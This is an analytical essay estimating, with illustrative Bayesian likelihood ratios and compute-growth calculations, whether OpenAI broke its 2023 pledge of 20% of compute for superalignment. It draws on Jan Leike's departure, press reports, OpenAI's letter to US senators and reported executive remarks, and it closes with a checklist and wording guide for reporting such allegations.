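Sam Altman replied to Leike's thread almost at once. According to ABC News, he wrote that he was "super appreciative" of Leike's contributions and very sad to see him leave. He said Leike was "right we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it" and promised a longer post within days.

In his reply to Leike, Altman agreed only that more work remained, which isn't an admission that OpenAI broke its pledge. He could have written the same if Leike's team had received every chip OpenAI had promised, since nobody at OpenAI claimed to have solved the alignment problem. He didn't respond to Leike's statement that the team had struggled for compute. His promise to do "a lot more" doesn't count as a pledge, because no observable conduct would clearly break it.

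Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints the longer post in full. In it, Altman and Brockman said they wanted to explain their "overall strategy" because Leike's departure had raised questions. They credited OpenAI with raising awareness of the risks of AGI, working to release GPT-4 safely, and adopting its Preparedness Framework. They expected future systems to use tools and act on people's behalf, which would take "an enormous amount of foundational work" to make safe, and they said it was fine if this delayed releases.

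Altman and Brockman don't mention compute, the 20%, or the team OpenAI had just dissolved. They do name scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI, as a hard problem that needs solving. It was one of the Superalignment team's research areas, so the post offers some reassurance that OpenAI was still interested in the subject, but it doesn't indicate the budget for that work.

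Altman and Brockman didn't say that the team had received the compute OpenAI promised, and this omission is slight evidence of a breach. Leike had complained about compute in public, and TechCrunch's source had already connected the shortage to the pledge. If OpenAI had kept the pledge, Altman and Brockman could have answered both in one sentence. But they may have left it out because they were writing about strategy and didn't want to argue with a colleague they had just thanked.

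Kahn then asked OpenAI about a sharper allegation, that executives had refused the team's requests while its budget was far below 20%. OpenAI didn't respond, and neither did Mira Murati or Bob McGrew, the two executives his sources named. The three non-responses should count as one, because employees normally leave such questions to the press office.

That week, OpenAI did deny another allegation. The actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded strikingly like hers. Kahn reports in the same article that OpenAI denied using her voice, even though it could not legally name the actress it said it had paid instead. This makes its silence about compute a little more telling, though checking who recorded a voice is quicker than reconstructing a year of chip allocations.

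Altman's reply, the longer post and the silence towards Kahn all fell within a few days, and the same few people probably decided on all three. Together they therefore provide about as much evidence as a single non-denial.

### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). The first of its 12 questions was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators asked what steps it had taken or would take to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating. They cited OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article.

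The senators' wording made the question easier for OpenAI to answer. They left out that the 20% was a share of the compute secured by July 2023, and they asked about AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. They also asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment, so the company could avoid giving one by answering yes.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by letter on 31 July, nearly two weeks before the deadline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI wrote in the letter that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not only to one team. The next day Altman posted on X that,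 "as we said last july", OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to company-wide safety work, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*.

So OpenAI did claim twice in two days that the pledge covered safety work throughout the company. The wording had also changed in other ways.

| Text | Share of what | For what work | Over what period |
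|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, 22 July 2024 | OpenAI's "computing resources" | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| OpenAI's letter, 31 July 2024 | Computing resources "we had secured" | AI safety, across the company | "A multi-year period" |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

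Someone who read only Altman's post could easily think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, a larger promise than the one it made in 2023. The words "at least" are also new and make the pledge sound stricter. But a much broader range of work now counted towards the 20%, and neither text included the original four-year deadline.

OpenAI wrote to the senators that it continued to uphold the commitment, which amounts to denying that it had broken the pledge. This denial deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter, since misleading senators in writing is risky. But companies draft such letters carefully, so the exact wording matters. OpenAI affirmed that it was keeping a promise to spend on safety of any kind, over an unspecified number of years. It gave no amount, and it did not deny that the Superalignment team had been short of compute or that executives had refused the team's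 requests.

OpenAI handled another question in the letter in much the same way. The senators asked it to give up any power to stop employees who raise concerns from selling their equity in tender offers. It replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which didn't address whether it would give up that power.

Kwon and Altman also mentioned new measures. Kwon pointed to a recently created safety and security committee, whose leaders, Engadget notes, included Altman. Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. Early access isn't evidence that OpenAI provided the chips, though it may do more for safety than a few thousand chips would.

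### Did the 20% cover safety across the company?

OpenAI was right that the compute wasn't reserved for one team, since it had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Leike corrected himself on this point in his interview with Filan that July. He first said that OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort", then added "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

That doesn't mean any safety work counted toward the pledge. OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of current models as separate work. Leike told Filan that many other teams now worked on aligning OpenAI's existing models, which his old team had once done, and that this probably involved more than a hundred people, or even hundreds. His own team had about 20. If the compute for that larger project counted, OpenAI might have met much of its pledge before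 announcing it.

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and then used them as follows:

- 2,000 for the Superalignment team
- 1,000 for other teams working on superintelligence alignment
- 12,000 for making ChatGPT and similar products safer
- 5,000 for detecting misuse

That is 20,000 chips for safety across the company, exactly 20% of the total, but only 3% of the total is for superintelligence alignment. The broad version also gets easier to keep as the company grows, because the 20% is measured against a fixed number of chips. If OpenAI later had 400,000 chips, it could meet the target by giving 5% of them to everything it called safety.

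The strongest argument for OpenAI is that nobody can draw an exact line between the two kinds of work. Leike said his team's methods should help align the next model, GPT-5, and that using them there would test whether they worked. OpenAI also expected teams' contributions to include scaling methods up to deployment. It might therefore be fair to count compute used to try a new oversight method on a commercial model toward the pledge. Counting compute used to block spam or reduce bias would be much harder to justify, because those tasks have little to do with controlling a system smarter than people.

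OpenAI has not published a memo or budget from 2023 showing that it had "always intended" the broader meaning. Without such evidence, its claim that the pledge covered safety in general looks like a redefinition, because it contradicts the announcement and appeared only after the complaints.

How the letter should change an outsider's estimate therefore depends on which pledge that person has in mind. If OpenAI had given 20% to superintelligence alignment, Kwon could have said so. He used the broader description instead, which makes a breach of the 2023 wording somewhat more likely, perhaps by a ratio of 1.5. A higher ratio would be hard to justify because the senators had used the phrase "AI safety" first, and Kwon may partly have been repeating their language.

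OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any figure since then for the compute it has spent on superintelligence alignment, or on safety as a whole. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He wasn't explaining the pledge, but if "safety-adjacent" work counted towards it, OpenAI could meet it with almost any allocation of chips.

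### Murati's reported remark

OpenAI's most damaging reply may be one it never meant to make public. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Leike had complained to Murati about his team's resources. According to the passage thezvi reproduces, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

Murati took part in decisions about the team's compute, according to Kahn's sources, so she would have known whether OpenAI was going to deliver it. If she did tell Leike that the whole commitment was unrealistic, that was an internal admission, made to the person best placed to argue with her. It would also undermine OpenAI's possible defences that most of the compute was due in the fourth year, or that other teams were using it on the same problem. If either were true, she could have told him to wait or named those teams,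 and she would hardly have called the whole commitment unrealistic.

The remark less clearly shows that OpenAI made the promise in bad faith. Murati may have concluded only later that the company couldn't spare the chips, which The New Yorker said could be worth more than a billion dollars. She also didn't sign the announcement. Leike was one of the two people who did, and judging by his interview with Filan, he thought in 2023 that OpenAI could deliver 20%.

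The evidence that Murati said this is second-hand. Farrow and Marantz paraphrase her and don't identify their source in the passage. It may well have been Leike, who spoke to them on the record for the same article. The passage includes no answer from Murati, and OpenAI's only objection in it, about the better hardware, comes just before the remark. The lack of an answer there doesn't establish agreement.

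The chance of a mistake limits how much the report can prove. Suppose an executive would make such a remark in 20% of cases where the company was breaking its pledge and in 1% where it was keeping it. Hearing the remark in person would then give a ratio of 20. Now suppose that in another 4% of both kinds of case, someone misremembers a milder remark as this one. The report would then appear in 24% of cases with a breach and 5% without, a ratio of just under 5. That is still stronger evidence than any of OpenAI's public replies, and Murati could strengthen or weaken it considerably by saying publicly whether the report is true.

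### Replies to the statements of 2026

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment, and Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Jacob Coxon. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks partly agreed with Coxon in public, but they were giving their own views, so their posts are not commitments or concessions by Anthropic.

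A spokesperson eventually replied. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and to have always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM describes as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That description is worth checking against the version in force, because Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause that February.

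Anthropic replied to Coxon's general accusation with a general assurance. He hadn't alleged that the company broke a pledge, so it had no specific fact to deny, and its reply should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it had broken one. Mrinank Sharma gave the company even less to answer, because his letter described pressures to set values aside without naming anything Anthropic had done. Even a warm and detailed response to him could hardly have been evidence about a pledge.

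In Zoë Hitzig's case, the text to compare with OpenAI's conduct is its published advertising principles, rather than anything it might say about her. Outside researchers can test a promise that adverts won't influence ChatGPT's answers, for example by asking the same questions with and without adverts. An assurance that OpenAI respects its users wouldn't help show whether it kept that promise.

OpenAI conceded more when researchers complained in November 2026 that its embedded assessors had less access than Altman had promised. It answered that standards didn't exist yet and that the relationships would deepen, but did not claim that the assessors already had the promised access.

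### What a rebuttal must contain

OpenAI could still settle the compute question with a page of figures. A rebuttal that others could rely on would need four things:

1. The base. OpenAI would have to state what it counted as secured on 5 July 2023, including chips on order. If the total is secret, it could call it 100 and give every other amount in proportion.
2. The period. It would have to give the allocation for each quarter since then, because a single total could hide three years of neglect and a late rush. It should also list the requests it refused, since refusals would break the pledge if researchers were entitled to up to 20% on request. For the quarters that remain until July 2027, it would need to give its budget.
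3. The work counted. It would have to name the projects and separate superintelligence alignment from the safety of current products. Readers who accept the broader definition could then add the two together, and those who don't could ignore the second figure.
4. An outside check. Someone whom OpenAI can't dismiss or overrule would have to compare the figures with the usage logs and purchase orders, and publish the result even if it is unfavourable. An auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement without revealing how many chips OpenAI owns.

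## Combining the evidence into a probability

OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would settle what happened to its 20% pledge, so outsiders have to estimate the answer. Most of the evidence is about how much compute the Superalignment team received. Whether that amount broke the pledge is a separate question, which depends on how one interprets the pledge. Every probability and likelihood ratio below is illustrative. The main reason for giving numbers is that readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the calculation.

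### Putting the percentages on the same base

The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% is presumably a share of what OpenAI was running at the time, so it has to be converted to a share of the July 2023 base before anyone compares it with the pledge. Let g be the company's compute at the later time divided by the July 2023 base. Then:

team's share of the 2023 base = team's share of compute at the time × g

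A team with 1 to 2% of the compute at the time therefore had between g and 2g per cent of the base.

| Growth (g) | Team's share of the July 2023 base | Against 20% a year | Against 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2% | Far short | Short |
| 3 | 3–6% | Far short | Borderline |
| 10 | 10–20% | Short, except at the very top | Comfortably met |

OpenAI has published figures that help in choosing a row. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar, the company's chief financial officer, gave its compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Gigawatts measure electrical power, though, and newer chips do more work per watt. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI converted the figures into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing capacity. It estimated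 about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 400,000 at the end of 2024. So power tripled in a year and capacity roughly quadrupled.

That suggests a g of 3 or 4, which is probably too high because the team lasted a little over ten months, not a year, and the base included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Suppose capacity was already growing fourfold a year in July 2023. If nothing was on order then, OpenAI would have been running about 3.3 times the base when it dissolved the team in May 2024. If the orders covered everything that arrived by the end of December, the base would equal the whole end-of-year fleet, and g in May would be only about 1.7. Friar writes that securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance", so the orders may have covered even more, in which case g could have been below 1.

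On the 20%-a-year reading, the team's share falls short under any of these assumptions. Even at 2%, the top of the reported range, the team would have needed a g of 10. The estimates of OpenAI's compute are rough, but not rough enough to allow that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives two estimates for the end of 2024, one based on power and one on reported spending. The highest figure in either range is 773,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times the central estimate for a year earlier. If capacity had grown that fast, and nothing had been on order, OpenAI would have been running about six times the base in May 2024, and 2% of that is 12% of the base. The 2023 figure is particularly uncertain, since rounding alone could make it wrong by a quarter, but even tenfold growth in a year would bring the team to only 15% of the base.

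The 5%-a-year reading makes it a much closer call. If OpenAI had no compute on order, the team would have had between 3.3 and 6.7% of the base by May 2024, and less earlier, when OpenAI was smaller. If the team's share of the company's compute stayed the same, it averaged between 2 and 4% of the base over the ten months, and any compute on order would lower that further. So the team probably got less than 5%. But the sources were giving round numbers, perhaps from memory, and if the team actually had 2.5% of the company's compute, it would have averaged almost 5% of the base. Any compute that other teams spent on the same problem would count too. Given these uncertainties, an outsider shouldn't be confident either way.

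### The chance that the team got far less than 20%

The aligned figures are only as reliable as the four people's accounts, so we next need to estimate how likely it is that the team really received far less than 20% of the July 2023 base. Even odds are a convenient starting point, though not the only reasonable one. In the excerpts that thezvi reproduces, The New Yorker's reporters describe the documents that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei compiled about Sam Altman as an accumulation of alleged deceptions with no "smoking gun". Someone persuaded by that pattern might start at 70%, but would then have to avoid counting it again as a reason to distrust the company's reply.

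| Evidence | Illustrative likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Leike's thread | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Fortune's sources, taken together | 4 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| OpenAI's non-denial | 1.5 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| The New Yorker's report | 4 | 72 to 1 | 98.6% |

Each ratio has to take the items above it into account. Leike's thread gets a 3 because someone whose team had a fifth of the 2023 compute would seldom describe the team as struggling. The 4 for Fortune also covers the team member who spoke to TechCrunch, who may have been one of Fortune's sources. The 1.5 covers all of OpenAI's non-answers together, including the letter to the senators. It also covers TechCrunch's questions about the team's resources, which OpenAI didn't immediately answer, according to a 2024 summary on the website OODA Loop.

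The New Yorker's report would deserve a ratio above 4 if it were the first report on the matter. Mira Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic could justify a ratio of nearly 5 by itself. But Leike may have been the source for that remark, and some of the people who gave the percentage may have spoken to Fortune two years earlier, so part of what The New Yorker found has already been counted.

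### Why six sources are not worth 729

The easiest mistake is to give each of Fortune's six sources a ratio of 3 and multiply. A reader who began at even odds would then reach 729 to 1 after one magazine article. Treating The New Yorker's four people and TechCrunch's one the same way, and keeping the 3 for Leike and the 1.5 for the company's reply, would raise the odds to almost 800,000 to 1, and hardly anyone should be that sure about a chip budget they have never seen.

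Multiplying in this way assumes that if the team had received its 20%, each of the six must have made a separate mistake. They could instead have shared one, for example by repeating a team leader's misunderstanding. Suppose that if the team had received its compute, there was a one-in-five chance of a shared mistake that all six would repeat, and that otherwise each person had a one-in-three chance of making the complaint. Suppose also that if the team was far short, all six would have complained.

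One source then gives a ratio of 2.1, three give 4.4, and six give just under 5. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the chance of a shared mistake, which is 5 here, so a hundred sources would also give 5. Each additional member of the same team adds very little after the third or fourth. The 4 in the table is slightly below this ceiling because Fortune's sources had presumably read Leike's thread.

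### Changing the weights

A result of 98.6% looks impressive, but four debatable numbers produced it. It should be possible to change them and see what is left.

| Change | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 to 1 | 98.6% |
| Start from 20% instead of 50% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| The New Yorker's report adds nothing to Fortune's | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Lower ratios throughout: 2, 2, 1.1 and 2 | 8.8 to 1 | 90% |
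| All the insiders rely on one informant (4 in total), and the company's reply counts for nothing | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Lower ratios throughout, starting from 20% | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |

In every row, it is more likely than not that the team received far less than 20% of the 2023 base, but this is practically certain in only some of them. "About 95%" is a reasonable summary for somebody who started at even odds and thinks the original weights are roughly right. It is a little below the calculated figure to allow for errors the calculation leaves out, such as a misquotation or a source with an unsuspected motive.

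Good evidence against the conclusion would also overturn it. Suppose OpenAI let an independent auditor compare its usage logs with its July 2023 orders, and the auditor reported that the team had received its full share. If that report were a thousand times more likely without a shortfall than with one, the odds would move from 72 to 1 in favour of a shortfall to about 14 to 1 against. If a spokesperson flatly denied the shortfall, and that denial were 0.3 times as likely with a shortfall as without one, the odds would still be about 22 to 1 in favour.

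### From the allocation to the pledge

Each reading of the pledge needs its own estimate of whether OpenAI broke it.

| What OpenAI promised for superintelligence alignment | Illustrative probability of a breach | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the base in every year | 85% | Other teams may have made up the difference |
| Up to 20% on request | 75% | The refused requests may not have been sound |
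| 5% of the base in every year | 60% | The team's share was close to the threshold |
| 20% in total, by any team, by July 2027 | 33% | The deadline hasn't passed |

The first row's probability is about 85%, which is the 95% chance of a large shortfall multiplied by a 90% chance that no other team filled the gap. For the second row, Kahn found that executives routinely rejected the team's requests for extra compute. If that is 90% likely to be right, and there is an 85% chance that at least one rejected request was sound, the result is a little over 75%. The third row's 60% is a judgement based on the aligned figures, which put the team somewhat below 5%.

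The last row uses the most lenient reading that OpenAI's July 2023 wording allows. On this reading, a shortage in the first year is hardly evidence of a breach, so the 72 to 1 ratio is of little use.

The growth of OpenAI's compute also makes this version of the pledge easy to keep. If the base was 100,000 H100-equivalents, the pledge requires the use of 20,000 for one year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million by the end of 2025, so using just over 1% of its fleet for a year would fulfill the pledge. If outstanding orders made the base twice as large, it would take a little over 2%. OpenAI could meet a target that small without trying, through ordinary research on supervising its newer models.

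For that reason, a sensible starting point is well below even odds, perhaps 1 to 4 in favour of a breach, or 20%. The closure of the team and Murati's reported remark both suggest that OpenAI had stopped planning to deliver the compute. If together they have a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. A reader who puts more trust in the report of Murati's remark could use a ratio of 4 and get 50%.

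OpenAI later said the 20% was for safety efforts across the company. The announcement doesn't support that reading, which would be even easier to satisfy. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's August 2026 estimate that its new safety monitoring needed about 20% extra compute. The matching figure doesn't show that OpenAI delivered what it promised, because the overhead is a share of the compute used by the monitored work, not of the chips secured by July 2023, and monitoring today's models is different from research on aligning superintelligence. On the company-wide reading, however, monitoring would count. If OpenAI monitored only a tenth of the fleet it had at the end of 2025, a 20% overhead would come to 34,000 H100-equivalents, well over a fifth of a base of 100,000, so a breach on that reading is very unlikely.

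Averaging the four readings, weighted by plausibility, is a poor way to report the case because it obscures how much the answer depends on the reading. With equal weights the average is 63%, but a reader who takes the pledge as a flat 20% should be fairly sure OpenAI broke it, while one who takes it as a total due in 2027 should lean toward thinking it didn't. They disagree about what the words meant, so more evidence about chips won't resolve it.

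Whether the company intended to keep its pledge also needs a separate estimate. thezvi discusses the pledge under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", which is a claim about what OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023. The figure of 1 to 2% is poor evidence for that claim, because the team would have received the same amount if the company had meant to keep the pledge and then found other uses for the chips.

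### The same steps for Brundage

Miles Brundage's statement that no frontier lab is ready for AGI is only weak evidence that OpenAI broke a particular pledge. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that it did. Brundage would have been about as likely to write the sentence if OpenAI had kept the pledge, but one might use a likelihood ratio of 1.1 because people who have watched a company break its word are slightly more inclined to call it unready. The odds then go from 3:7 to 3.3:7, and the probability from 30% to 32%.

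The 30% must also be about a specific pledge. Otherwise, there is nothing to compare with OpenAI's conduct, and the 32% isn't the probability of any definite claim.

Ratios close to 1 can still mislead a reader when many are multiplied together. Ten statements like Brundage's, at 1.1 each, would take a reader from 30% to 53% if they were independent. They very likely aren't, because people who work on AGI safety tend to think the world is unprepared, and this shared belief would lead them to make all ten statements whether or not anyone had broken a pledge. Once a reader has allowed for that, the other nine statements should have ratios so close to 1 that they can be ignored after the first is counted.

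### Is this false precision?

Many people will distrust this estimate, with good reason. The four ratios are guesses rather than figures calculated from past cases, but multiplying them produces a number that looks like a measurement. Their errors multiply too. If all four ratios are twice as high as they should be, the product is 16 times too high, and the true odds are 4.5 to 1 instead of 72 to 1. A person who dislikes OpenAI could also choose ratios that lead to the conclusion that it broke its pledge.

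All of this is true, which is why nobody should report the result as 98.6%. But people who avoid numbers usually make the same judgements without noticing. A writer who states that "numerous insiders have confirmed" the allegation has in effect multiplied the sources together, and readers can't tell whether the writer checked for overlap. Numbers make the mistake visible, because anyone who sees 3 written down six times for six members of the same team can ask what would justify that.

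Readers can also use the numbers to find where they disagree. Two readers who end at 95% and 69% can compare their weights, and may discover that they agree on Fortune's sources but started from different opinions of OpenAI. Arguing about those opinions is more useful than arguing about whether the evidence is "strong".

Epoch AI's work on compute is a good example of how to handle rough numbers. It warns that the estimates in its May newsletter are more tentative than its usual data. In its documentation, it estimates 384,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2024, with a range of 276,000 to 485,000, and gets 506,000 when it uses reported cloud spending instead. The second method uses different information, so the gap between the estimates is a fair indication of how wrong either might be. The two estimates for the end of 2025 are nearly the same, at 1.74 and 1.64 million. Outsiders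 can't check a resignation statement as neatly, but they can calculate the probability twice, once with weights a defender of the company would accept and once with a critic's. If the results fall on opposite sides of 50%, they can honestly report only that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The method doesn't help much against motivated reasoning. Choosing the starting probability before reading the allegation would help, but most people hear the allegation first. Asking someone who disagrees with you to choose the weights is more practical.

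### A checklist

1. Copy the pledge word for word from the company's own document, with its date and version. If no observable conduct would break it, stop there.
2. List the reasonable readings and write down what would break the pledge on each.
3. Convert every reported figure to the base and period that the pledge used.
4. Read the complete resignation statement, not a report of it. Mark the sentences that the speaker would have been less likely to write if the company had kept the pledge.
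5. Find out what the speaker had signed, and what the company had released them from by that date.
6. Ask how often somebody like the speaker would leave and complain anyway.
7. Trace each supporting account to its origin. Give accounts that may share a mistake one ratio between them.
8. Write down exactly which facts the company denied, if any. Treat several evasive replies as one.
9. Choose a starting probability, preferably with someone who disagrees with you, and multiply.
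10. Repeat the sum with lower ratios, and again without the strongest item.
11. Report each reading separately, and say which record would change your mind.

### Words for the result

Most people who report on a resignation won't want to print odds. They can use ordinary words instead, as long as each word always means about the same probability. The bands below are a suggestion.

| Wording | When to use it | Example |
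|---|---|---|
| "Broke the pledge" | Above 95% on every reasonable reading, normally with records or an admission | None of the cases discussed |
| "Very probably broke it, if it meant …" | 80–95% on the stated reading | OpenAI, 20% in every year |
| "Probably broke it, if it meant …" | 65–80% | OpenAI, up to 20% on request |
| "May have broken it, if it meant …" | 35–65% | OpenAI, 5% in every year |
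| "Has not been shown to have broken it" | Below 35% | OpenAI, 20% in total by July 2027 |
| "Revised the pledge" | The company openly announced the change | Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 |
| "Criticised the company" | The statement has a ratio near 1 on any pledge | Brundage on readiness for AGI |
| "Disappointed its staff" | Nobody has found a pledge | The closure of the AGI Readiness team |

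The verb used to report each statement needs the same care. Leike "complained of a shortage of compute", and unnamed members of his team "alleged" that OpenAI had not delivered what it promised. Writing that Leike "revealed" a broken pledge would attribute to him an allegation he didn't make and present it as proven.

OpenAI very probably broke its 2023 compute pledge if it promised 20% in every year, as many people understood it to. If it promised 20% in total over four years, it has until July 2027 to deliver, and nobody outside the company knows how much it has delivered so far.
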